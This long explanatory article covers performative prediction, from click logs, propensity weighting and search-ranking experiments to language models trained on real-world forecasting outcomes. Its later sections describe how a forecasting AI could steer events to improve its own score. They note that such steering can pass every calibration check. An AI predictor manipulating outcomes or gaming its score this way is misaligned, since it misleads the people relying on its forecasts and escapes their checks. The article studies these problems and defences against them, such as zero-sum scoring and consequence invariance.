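News sites, shops and search engines record clicks only on what their systems show, so they don't learn whether people would have clicked on something else. A hospital that treats every flagged patient has a similar gap in its records, because it never finds out what would have happened to those patients without treatment. Websites can fill the gap more easily, since showing someone a different article rarely does any harm. They can make some choices at random and record the probability of each, whereas a hospital would have to leave some patients without a score.

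### Why clicks are endogenous

Suppose a news site has two articles, A and B, and one slot at the top of its home page. A model predicts how likely each visitor is to click on each article, and the site shows the one with the higher prediction. If A always has the higher prediction, the log will contain clicks on A but none on B, however good B is. A model retrained on this log has no evidence in favour of B, so the site keeps showing A.

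When a system shows many items, their order has a similar but milder effect. People tend to read search results from the top and may stop at the first one that looks adequate, so a result's click rate depends on its rank as well as its relevance. An engineer who uses clicks to measure relevance will overestimate the relevance of the top result, because some of its clicks are due to its position.

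The setting is performative as long as nobody chooses what to show in order to improve the score. It becomes strategic if publishers write headlines to rank higher, or if engineers keep the variants that make their own click predictions come true.

### Performative power and the search experiment

*Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure of how strongly a platform can influence the people who use it. Let U be the users and F a set of changes the platform could make. Write z(u) for user u's data as things stand and z_f(u) for the same user's data after change f. Performative power is

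P = sup_{f∈F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u∈U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

the largest average shift in users' data that any of those changes would cause. It limits how much a firm can gain by steering, as opposed to learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm with no performative power to a price taker in economics, which has to accept market conditions as it finds them.

*Performative Power* applies the measure to Narayanan and Kalyanam's (2015) observational study of search advertising. They found that moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, 21% of the second slot's click rate. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment on live search engines without access to their algorithms. They had in mind the Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for demoting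 rival shopping-comparison services and giving its own a prominent box.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepted each page of search results, picked an arrangement at random and displayed it about 40 milliseconds later. It could swap two of the top three results, hide ads and shopping boxes, or leave the page alone. If someone repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement so that nobody would notice the results changing. The 85 participants used it in their everyday searching from September 2023 to January 2024. The researchers dropped each person's first four days, when people may behave differently because they know they are in a study, and any clicks the extension couldn't classify reliably. This left 45,625 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

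| Change to the page | Share of clicks the top result lost |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% (from a click rate of 43% to 24%) |
| Moved down two places | More than half (a fall of 27 points) |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Shopping box added, and moved down one place | 53% |
| Ads and shopping box added, and moved down one place | 66% |

The last four rows cover only the 3.2% of searches where Google would normally show a shopping box. The extension could hide elements but not create them, so "added" describes the normal page compared with one where the extension hid the element.

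In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. Google's ranking is therefore close to performatively stable, meaning that it looks optimal on the data its own use produces. The same was true of the other rankings in the experiment, so an engineer who checked any of them against its own click log would have found it confirmed. Google's usual order did carry some information, since its normal top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when placed there.

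Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show how an investigator might use such numbers. Suppose a shopping site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those visitors arrive while the site ranks first or second. If a change like those in the table reduces the site's clicks in those positions by about 53%, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, so the percentages may not hold for the general public. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the UK. The Bing results suggest a larger effect but come from only about 600 searches. The design also assumes that a rearranged page doesn't change how someone behaves on later searches. That seems reasonable for small swaps, but a Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had to be stopped after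 one week because users reacted to the poorer results.

### What an intervention ledger records

The extension worked because it recorded which arrangement each person got and chose the arrangement by a known random rule. An intervention ledger does this for every decision a system makes. For the news site, one entry could look like this:

| Field | Example | What an evaluator can compute with it |
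|---|---|---|
| Time | 8:14 on 3 March | Comparisons within the same hour or day, which keep exogenous drift out |
| Model version | Ranker 4.2 | A separate score for each version, and how the data changed after an update |
| Prediction | 10% for A, 9% for B | Calibration, and the effect of the prediction itself on the outcome |
| Action taken | Showed A | The click rate of each article in each position |
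| Propensity | 0.9 | Weights that correct for unequal exposure |
| Alternatives available | A and B | Which other policies the log can be used to score |
| Who was exposed | Reader 5512, slot visible on screen | Results for each kind of reader, with people who never saw the slot left out |
| What followed | No click | The loss on this case |
| Window | 30 minutes | Outcomes measured over equal periods, and later effects if the window is long |

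The system has to record propensities when it acts. Propensities calculated later from a newer model will be wrong, because that model would have made different choices.

The time field matters whenever propensities change. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a test in which The Washington Post put an AI-written answer above the ordinary search results for some readers. The test covered 37,561 readers between 1 October and 7 November 2024, a period that included the US presidential election, and the newspaper varied the share of readers who got AI answers from day to day. If it had assigned more readers to the AI answers in election week, a plain comparison would have counted reading caused by the election as an effect of the answers. An evaluator who knows each day's share can avoid this by comparing readers who arrived on the same day. In this test, adjusting for the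 week and for readers' earlier behaviour changed the estimates little.

A log should also record the intended change to a ranking separately from the change actually made. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes an experiment at the hiring marketplace Thumbtack. The site left the ranking unchanged for half its traffic and divided the rest equally among 11 swaps of two positions, so each swap had a 4.55% chance of being assigned. But the site could swap positions 10 and 11 only if a search returned at least 11 professionals. If an analyst compared searches where that swap was completed with all other searches, the swapped group would contain only long lists. Recording the intended swap for every search lets the analyst compare lists of similar length.

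### Correcting for unequal exposure

Suppose that over 10,000 visits the news site shows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A gets 900 clicks and B gets 120. The raw counts favour A by more than seven to one, but mostly because far more visitors saw it. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each click by the probability of the action that led to it:

- A: 900 / 0.9 = 1,000 clicks
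- B: 120 / 0.1 = 1,200 clicks

These are estimates of how many clicks each article would have received if the site had shown it on all 10,000 visits. The method works because the weight on each click cancels the probability that the site showed the article. If the site shows B with probability p to a visitor who would click on it, the log contains that click with probability p. The analyst counts a logged click as 1/p clicks, so that visitor adds one click to the estimate on average.

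In this simple case the analyst could have compared click rates instead, 10% for A and 12% for B. The analyst needs the weights when the propensity differs between visitors. Suppose half the visits come from keen readers and half from casual readers. Keen readers click on A 16% of the time and on B 18%, while casual readers click on A 4% of the time and on B 6%. The site shows A to keen readers with probability 0.9 and to casual readers with probability 0.1.

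| | Visits shown A | Clicks on A | Visits shown B | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen readers | 4,500 | 720 | 500 | 90 |
| Casual readers | 500 | 20 | 4,500 | 270 |
| Total | 5,000 | 740 | 5,000 | 360 |

A's click rate is now 14.8% and B's is 7.2%, although both kinds of reader prefer B. Dividing each group's clicks on an item by the probability that the group was shown it gives 720/0.9 + 20/0.1 = 1,000 clicks for A and 90/0.1 + 270/0.9 = 1,200 for B, which are the correct totals if every reader were shown both.

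The same log can score a policy that nobody has tried. In general, if a new policy would take action a for visitor x with probability π(a | x), its estimated average outcome is

V(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ] · yᵢ,

where aᵢ is the action the site took on visit i, pᵢ its recorded propensity and yᵢ the outcome. A policy of showing B to keen readers and A to casual ones would get about 90/0.1 + 20/0.1 = 1,100 clicks, fewer than showing B to everybody.

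Weighting removes the bias but leaves the noise. In the first example, the two click rates differ by 2 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 9,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 points. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly −0.1 to 4.1 points, and A may still be the better article. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from B, which only 1,000 visitors saw. If the site had shown each article 5,000 times, the standard error would have been about 0.6 points and the same difference would have been convincing.

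The noise grows as the propensity shrinks. At a propensity of 0.001, the site would show B about ten times, each click would count as 1,000, and the standard error of B's click rate would be around 10 percentage points. If the site always shows A, B's propensity is zero, and the log is equally consistent with click rates of 0% and 50% for B, no matter how many visits it covers. Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, which requires that every action the evaluator wants to judge had some chance of occurring for every kind of visitor.

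### Learning from systems that did not randomise

Many systems always take the action their model ranks highest, so their logs lack deliberate randomness. A change of ranking algorithm can sometimes substitute for it, because the same result may rank second under the old algorithm and fourth under the new one. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) uses such differences to measure the effect of position. On Google Drive's search, its estimates were close to those from a randomized experiment. But the two algorithms gave identical top fives for 75% of queries, and even where the lists differed, about three-quarters of the results kept their rank, so only around 6% of the results shown were useful for the measurement. That was enough because position affects all documents in roughly the same way, but it would not be enough to estimate the value of one document that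 both algorithms ranked low.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, the 2022 paper by Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, asks when records alone reveal what a prediction does to the outcome. The quantity they want is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for someone with features x if the system outputs the prediction ŷ. Anyone who knew M could evaluate a new model before deploying it, by putting the new model's predictions in place of ŷ.

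Ordinary records don't determine M, because a trained model gives one fixed prediction for any set of features. Suppose the outcome is Y = 2x + 0.5ŷ and the model outputs ŷ = 2x. Every record then also fits Y = 3x, where the prediction has no effect, and Y = 1.5ŷ, where the prediction does everything. The three formulas disagree as soon as someone deploys a different model. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang find three situations in which the records do single out the right one:

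- The predictions contain some randomness, for example because an organisation adds noise to protect people's privacy.
- The model is more complicated than the process it predicts. If ŷ = 2x + x² and the direct effect of x is known to be a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions.
- The predictions are discrete, such as yes or no. People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike but get different predictions, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff is the prediction's doing.

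Only randomness works without assumptions about the shape of the effects. The other two methods require the effects of the features and of the prediction to add together without interacting. If they interact, a cutoff shows the effect only for people near it.

In simulations based on US census data, all three conditions worked, and even a little noise in the predictions was enough. When none of the conditions held, a model that used the old predictions as an input did worse on data from a new system than one that ignored them, despite having 200,000 records to learn from.

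All of this requires a record of the predictions. Without one, analysts can learn only how features related to outcomes under the old model. If each unit of prediction moves the outcome by α, switching to a new model adds a squared error of α² times the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions, and more data from the old model doesn't reduce this error. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang noted that benchmark datasets seldom included the predictions. Propensities don't replace recorded predictions, at least where people see the prediction. If a shop tells a customer that a film is a "95% match", the number may affect the choice as much as the film's place on the page.

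A regulator usually has neither randomized recommendations to study nor the platform's cooperation. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) shows that events outside the platform can sometimes take the place of an experiment. In the paper's two-equation model, what someone watches this week depends on last week's viewing, last week's recommendations and chance. This week's recommendations depend on this week's viewing and last week's recommendations, with no randomness.

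To isolate the effect of recommendations, an auditor needs people with the same recent viewing but different recommendations. Suppose a news event changes what people watch in the first week, and the platform adjusts its recommendations. Those adjustments partly carry over into the second week, when another event shifts viewing. Some people will then have watched the same things in the second week but received different recommendations because of the first event, and the auditor can compare what they watch in the third week. Cheng and colleagues prove that two such shocks in a row are enough if the platform reacts to them, and that one generally isn't. A single shock can be enough if all the effects are linear and the auditor observes people for longer.

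They tested the idea on a simulated recommender, where the correct value for one user's average rating was 4.76. A model that took only the previous step into account gave an estimate of about 4.7. The simulated user remembered three steps, but an auditor who allowed for all three would have needed data on 27 combinations of past ratings and recommendations, and 4 of these never appeared in 751 steps. The simpler model was wrong about the user's memory but could still produce an estimate. The method's weak point is its assumption that shocks affect only viewing. An election that changed people's tastes and also led the platform to change its rules by hand would violate that assumption.

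### When a missing click is a success

The 2024 browser experiment used clicks to measure a search engine's influence, but studies from 2026 examine search pages where an AI-written answer may leave people with no reason to click. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of Google users, who clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to ordinary results pages but only 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. The summaries may not account for the whole difference, because Google chooses which searches get one and may choose simple factual questions that lead to few clicks anyway. The panel data don't include the probability of a summary appearing for each search, so researchers can't reweight the data to correct for this. A browser extension that hid the summaries at random, as the 2024 extension hid ads, could measure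 their effect directly.

A randomised test can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) evaluates, across 12 randomised experiments, a model that predicts "good abandonment", when a user leaves without clicking because the page has already answered the question. In one experiment, a new ranking model improved the click measures, but predicted good abandonment fell. In another, a click measure got worse, but predicted good abandonment rose and longer-run engagement gave no evidence against an improvement. A company that looked only at clicks could have made the wrong decision in both cases.

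However, the alternative measure is a prediction trained on past behaviour, so a new kind of results page could make it inaccurate too. The study checks it against the number of search sessions per user, but only in experiments where that number changed significantly. Many changes to a search engine are too small to have that effect, so there is less reason to trust the measure when evaluating them.

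### What a ledger misses

Some missing fields distort estimates more than others. In the example with keen and casual readers, if the site lost both the propensities and the record of which kind of reader made each visit, an analyst would see that each article appeared on half the visits, assume a propensity of 0.5, and estimate 1,480 clicks for A and 720 for B. If the site had kept the record of reader type, the analyst could have recovered the correct propensities of 0.9 and 0.1 by counting. People outside the company can usually see even fewer fields. Research tools such as *SearchLog* (2026), a browser extension that captures search logs in laboratory studies, work from the user's side, where the model version and the propensities are not visible.

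Other actions never enter the ledger. Suppose an editor emails subscribers about A on some mornings. Random choice still makes the comparison between A and B fair on those mornings, but the result may not hold on mornings without an email, and the ledger doesn't show which mornings had one. The problem is worse if the unrecorded action depends on the recorded one. If another team's software emails each reader whichever article the home page left out, people who saw A on the page also get an email about B, and any estimate of the home page's effect made from the ledger includes the effect of the email. Readers also share articles, so what the site shows one person can change what another clicks on.

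Slow changes in taste are harder to detect. Suppose sensational headlines raise clicks per visit by 5% but drive away 1% of readers every week. The site would get about 3% more clicks than otherwise after two weeks, but about 5% fewer after ten. A 30-minute window records only the gain. Lengthening the window isn't enough if the site randomises each visit separately, because every reader then sees both kinds of headline, and each departure reduces later clicks for both versions. At even odds, only about 1 in 1,000 readers would happen to see sensational headlines on ten visits in a row.

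The remedy is to assign each person to one version and keep them there. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes such a test on an app platform that showed users between one and six ads per search. Each of about 5.06 million users stayed in the same group for 66 days, starting in September 2023. A test like this can detect habits that form within two months, but not anything that takes a year to develop. It also needs many more people than a test that randomises every search, because each person provides one comparison instead of dozens.

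## Language models scored on real-world events

Elections and court rulings usually turn out the same way whether or not a language model forecasts them, unlike clicks on a website, and anyone can look up the results. This makes them among the best sources of exogenous outcomes for training and testing a model, at least until people start to act on its forecasts.

### Training on events that have already happened

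Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model with 32 billion parameters, to forecast events in the news. They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. Each training example went through four steps:

1. The researchers froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generated a yes-or-no question about something due to be settled later.
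2. The model received only material published by the cutoff date. It reasoned in text and gave a probability p between 0.001 and 0.999, and it did this four times for each question.
3. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used later articles to decide whether the event had happened. It had no access to the forecasts, and the researchers dropped questions that it couldn't settle with high confidence.
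4. Each forecast earned the reward y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p), where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Training then made the reasoning behind above-average forecasts more likely, where the average was over the four attempts at the same question.

This reward is the log score, a proper scoring rule like the Brier score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

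The 5,120 training questions had cutoff dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and all the events resolved after Qwen3-32B's original training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The test questions had later cutoff dates. The researchers generated 500 of them in the same way and took another 293 from Metaculus, a public forecasting site where people write the questions.

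| | Brier score, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, Metaculus | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Training cut the Brier score by 27% on the Metaculus questions and by about 19% on the generated ones. However, the untrained model was hardly better than someone who answers 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

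The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which has about seven times as many parameters but was not trained on outcomes. The comparison shows that training on outcomes can matter more than size, but not which model would win if both were trained this way. All the researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose platform generated the data, so an independent replication would make the result more convincing.

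*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,568 resolved events from Polymarket, a prediction market, with 18.8 million dated news articles, so that a model can research each event as of several past dates. Search tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models tested, but none matched the market's own prices from the same dates. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because most of the questions have more than two possible answers.

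### What keeps the outcomes exogenous

Turtel and colleagues describe their outcomes as independent of the model, and the timing of their experiment supports this. All questions and outcomes were fixed before training began, so no forecast made in training could have affected an event. The model that judged the outcomes sometimes made mistakes, but these couldn't depend on the forecasts because it never received them. Leakage is still possible, for example if an article that reveals the result is dated too early. Ye and colleagues warn of this and screen their events for it.

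The same timing prevents either test from detecting any influence the model has on outcomes, because a replayed event's recorded outcome stays the same whatever the model forecasts. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate feedback loops in deployment, so their results describe how well the model forecasts when nobody acts on its forecasts.

Three changes could make outcomes depend on a model's forecasts. If many people read the forecasts, a forecast that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money. If people trade on the forecasts, large orders move prices, and rivals may respond to the orders. If the model has power to act, it could help bring about the events it forecasts.

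The effect can also appear in a model's next version, as it does with retrained clinical scores, if that version learns from events that the first version's forecasts influenced. Masking later articles does not remove the effect, because the forecasts influenced the outcomes themselves.

### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability p that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and that the run then happens with probability

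q = 0.2 + 0.6p.

The newspaper first publishes a 30% chance of a run for each of many similar banks. It finds that 38% of them have runs, retrains its model on these records and publishes 38%. The run rate then rises to 42.8%, and to 45.7% after another round of retraining. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 50%. The process settles there because a forecast of 50% produces runs at 50% of banks.

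As with clinical scores, retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions. For a straight-line response, the slope must be between −1 and 1, and here it is 0.6. The 2020 paper that introduced performative prediction proves a similar result for a broad class of models, if the data are not too sensitive to the model.

The forecast at which retraining stops is calibrated, but it doesn't have the best score:

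| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 30% | 38% | 0.242 |
| 38% | 42.8% | 0.247 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

Retraining made the score slightly worse at every step. The expected score is 0.25 − 0.2(p − 0.5)², so the only calibrated forecast, 50%, gets the worst score. Publishing 0% or 100% gets the best score available, even though either forecast is miscalibrated by 20 percentage points.

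These are examples of the two standard solutions in performative prediction. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that results from deploying it, so θ_S is stable if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, so θ_O is optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)). In the bank example, 50% is stable because an evaluator with records of banks that received this forecast would find no better forecast for them. The optimal forecasts are 0% and 100%, but an evaluator can discover this only by publishing them.

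To see why a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty, split the expected Brier score into two parts:

expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the penalty for miscalibration. The second is the variance of the outcome, which measures how hard the event is to predict. If the forecast can't affect q, the variance is fixed, and the forecaster does best by reporting p = q. If the forecast does affect q, she can accept some miscalibration in return for an event that is easier to predict. Moving the forecast from 50% to 100% adds a penalty of 0.04 but cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.16.

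The Brier score is also the same at 0% and at 100%, although four times as many banks have runs at 100%. A forecaster who cares only about her score therefore has no reason to prefer the outcome with fewer runs.

The log score used in *Future-as-Label* has the same weakness. It rules out forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%, because the penalty for being wrong even once would be infinite. But in this example the highest-scoring forecasts are about 16.5% and 83.5%, and the event then happens 30% and 70% of the time, respectively. The honest forecast of 50% again scores worse than any nearby forecast.

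An objection is that ordinary training would never find these forecasts, since retraining on past records leads to 50%. This is correct for the retraining described here, but Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a predictor could still come to steer outcomes:

- It searches over possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent (the usual small adjustments to a model's parameters) selects it. Competition between firms is one example.
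- It learns from historical data alone, but generalises to pursuing a good score in a setting where it can affect the outcome.
- Developers build powerful models by some process that doesn't rely on gradient updates at all.

Selection would have the same effect here as it did for the traffic program with a barrier. If the newspaper keeps whichever version of its model has the best live Brier score, a version that always outputs 100% will beat the calibrated one.

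### Calibrated forecasts exist, but may explain nothing

Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public prediction can defeat itself, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, replied with fixed-point theorems. If the chance of an event changes smoothly with the published forecast, a graph of the chance against the forecast must cross the line where the two are equal, and the forecast at that crossing comes true on average. The theorems proved that such a forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find it.

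They also need the response to be continuous. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives an example based on Covid-19 where it isn't. A government intervenes if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, and the intervention lowers the true probability from 80% to 25%. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 50% makes the true probability 25% and any other forecast leaves it at 80%.

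Perdomo shows that a forecaster who may randomise can nevertheless find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however the outcome responds to them. In the Covid-19 example, she could publish 50% on a randomly chosen 45% of occasions and 50.1% on the others. The government intervenes only after a forecast of 50.1%, and many infections follow on about half of all occasions. A checker who treats 50% and 50.1% as the same forecast will therefore find the forecasts calibrated.

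Perdomo states the requirement in terms of such checks. For every test c in some chosen collection,

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε,

where x stands for the features of the case, p for the published forecast and y for the outcome. A test might pick out small banks with forecasts near 30%, for example, and the condition then limits the average error in that group. Richer collections make the guarantee stronger. His method converts any algorithm that stays calibrated against an adversary into a forecaster that meets the condition, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases. It assumes that outcomes are bounded and that forecasts affect outcomes but not features. The forecaster also has to publish real forecasts to learn how the world responds.

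This answers Morgenstern, but Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass all such tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes and having the highest possible performative risk. The bank example is such a case. Every bank gets a forecast of 50% and half of them have runs, but the forecasts don't indicate which half. An outsider would conclude that runs are as unpredictable as coin tosses and that the newspaper has no effect on them. Both would be wrong, since the newspaper could cut the rate to 20%.

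The newspaper shouldn't necessarily aim for a better score. If it published 0% for some banks and 100% for others, its forecasts would separate safe banks from endangered ones, but only because it had endangered some of them. Perdomo suggests reconsidering what the loss function should measure. A society that wants fewer runs could include the number of runs in the loss. This would favour publishing 0%, which is false at one bank in five, so honesty and good outcomes can conflict even when everyone agrees on the goal.

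### Forecasts conditional on the action taken

Often a forecast affects the outcome only by informing a decision. The forecaster can then give one probability for each possible decision. In the Covid-19 example, she would publish two probabilities, 25% if the government intervenes and 80% if it doesn't. Both remain correct after she publishes them. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures separately for each emissions scenario.

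Boeken and colleagues prove that, if all one knows is which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast is connected with the outcome only through the action. They concede that this assumption may be hard to justify in practice. It fails, for example, if people read the Covid-19 forecast and stay at home without waiting for the government, because infections then depend on the forecast as well as on the official decision. The actions also have to be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish, so the forecast can still influence what he orders.

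A forecaster may have no reason to report a correct forecast, even when one exists. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, restated here as a company choosing between two plans to make a product succeed. The true chance of success is 50% under plan A and 25% under plan B, and the company adopts the plan with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the company picks A and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she claims that A has only a 20% chance, the company picks B, which is easier to predict, and her score improves to about 0.19. Because the company never tries plan A, nobody can check her forecast for it against an outcome.

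Boeken and colleagues prove that classical scoring rules fail in general, and the cause is the same. If a rule gives better expected scores for some events than for others, there is some way for forecasts to influence actions under which misreporting improves the forecaster's expected score. They examine three repairs, and the example shows how each would work.

The company pays the forecaster 1 if the product succeeds, plus a small bonus for accuracy, such as 0.2 times (1 minus her Brier score). She then expects 0.65 for an honest report and about 0.41 for the false one. The bonus has to be smaller than the gap in expected success between the plans, here 0.25, or it could tempt her to steer again. The company must therefore know something about that gap in advance. It must also put its goals into numbers. Hudson objects that this is often hard, and that the method can fail if the outcome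 changes what the company wants.

**Removing the advantage of easy events.** The evaluator subtracts an estimate of the outcome's variance from the score, so that only the miscalibration penalty (p − q)² remains. If n cases received the forecast p and a share s of them had the event, an unbiased estimate of the penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

In the bank example, this gives an expected penalty of 0 for publishing 50% and 0.04 for publishing 100%, so the honest forecast again has the lower penalty. But the method needs at least two outcomes for each action that occurs, so it can't score a forecast of a single election. It also gives the company's forecaster no reason to tell the truth about plan A, because lying about it no longer helps her score but doesn't hurt it either.

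**Randomising the action.** The company sometimes adopts the plan with the lower forecast at random, and divides the forecaster's score by the recorded probability of adopting the plan it chose. This is the inverse propensity weighting used for click logs, which Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues applied to forecasts in 2011. Her expected total is then the sum of her scores on both plans, which she can't change by influencing the choice. Lying about A now lowers that total by 0.09. But the company must be willing to adopt any plan on the list, however bad. Making the bad choices very rare doesn't help much, because the scores then become extremely noisy.

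A simpler way to reduce the problem is to forecast only the near future. Boeken and colleagues mention a 2021 study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland, in which Bracher and colleagues used horizons so short that new public-health measures would hardly affect the numbers. Short horizons keep the outcomes close to exogenous, but a government planning for next season needs longer forecasts.

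### Scoring several forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes a repair that involves neither random choices nor a statement of the company's goals. The company asks at least two forecasters for conditional forecasts and pays each according to how much better she did than the others. For forecaster i,

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − average of s(pⱼ) over the other forecasters j,

where s is a proper scoring rule applied to the forecasts for the action that the company took. The payments always add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the company towards an easy event, her rivals' scores rise as much as hers, so she gains nothing.

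Suppose the company believes the more favourable forecast for each plan, and both forecasters claim that plan A has a 20% chance. The company picks B, and each forecaster gets zero. If one switches to the true 50%, the company picks A. Her expected Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.34 for her rival, so she gains 0.09 by telling the truth. Overstating a plan's chance also fails. If both claim a 60% chance for B, the company picks B, and either forecaster can gain by reporting the true 25%.

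Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the company takes the action it most prefers and the forecasts for that action are honest. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The company can search a long list of actions by repeatedly splitting it in half, so about ten rounds are enough for 1,000 options.

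The forecasts need to be conditional. In the bank example, suppose two forecasters compete on a single unconditional forecast, and the newspaper publishes only the first one's number. If both say 50%, they tie. If the first switches to 100%, the chance of a run becomes 80%, and her expected score is 0.20, which beats her rival's 0.25. The zero-sum payment therefore rewards her for moving the outcome towards her own forecast.

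The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. A forecaster who understands plan B better than her rival expects to win whenever the company picks B, which may give her a new reason to steer the company towards B. Hudson calls loosening this assumption the main theoretical task ahead. The payments also protect only weakly against errors about actions the company rejects, unless it randomises among the actions it considers acceptable.

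The evidence so far comes from a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network sets the true probabilities. Hudson deliberately let the training process account for how predictions changed the decision. Without the zero-sum payment, models became most accurate on the actions the simulated user took. Their accuracy across all actions improved early but then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With the payment, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user did better.

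In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer outcomes through their predictions. Scoring two different predictions from the same model against each other removed this behaviour faster than training the models where their predictions had no influence. This result is encouraging, but nothing in the environment resembles a language model reading the news, and Hudson calls for tests with real data.

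### Predictors trained without feedback from their consequences

Developers can try to build a predictor that has no stake in what its predictions cause, instead of changing the payment. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for such a system in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Several of them work at LawZero, the nonprofit laboratory Yoshua Bengio founded to develop it. The predictor should approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset.

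Their central requirement, consequence invariance, is that training may not reward, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on the effects of deployed forecasts, as well as the newspaper's practice of keeping whichever version has the best live score. The predictor may still learn to predict the consequences of its own forecasts, and developers may record those consequences and use them as ordinary data in a later training run.

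The training in *Future-as-Label* appears to meet the informal version of this requirement, because its outcomes were settled before the model made any forecast. It would no longer meet it if developers chose between versions of the model by their scores on events that the published forecasts had influenced.

The formal version uses symmetry. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely given the past and the prior, swapping them should not change how training proceeds. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A predictor could drive the number towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10. These forecasts would all be perfectly calibrated, so no calibration test could reveal the steering.

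This predictor fails the symmetry requirement because its forecasts at −5 should mirror those at +5, but it pushes the number upward from both. But a predictor that steers the number towards zero passes, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the property is hard to verify by observing a system's outputs.

A separate rule covers what the system publishes. A deployed forecast q for event y, given information x, should satisfy the consistency constraint

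q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. In other words, the predictor should still endorse the number after taking account of the effect of publishing it. In the bank example the only solution is 50%, so the system accepts the worst possible Brier score for the sake of consistency.

Other cases have several consistent forecasts or none. If a forecast of at least 50% makes a run 90% likely and any lower forecast makes it 10% likely, both 10% and 90% are consistent. Ordinary program code outside the predictor then chooses between them by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as taking the one with less predicted harm. In the Covid-19 example no forecast is consistent, and the code can choose the one with the smallest discrepancy. That forecast would be just above 50% when the true probability is 25%, so a conditional forecast would be far more useful.

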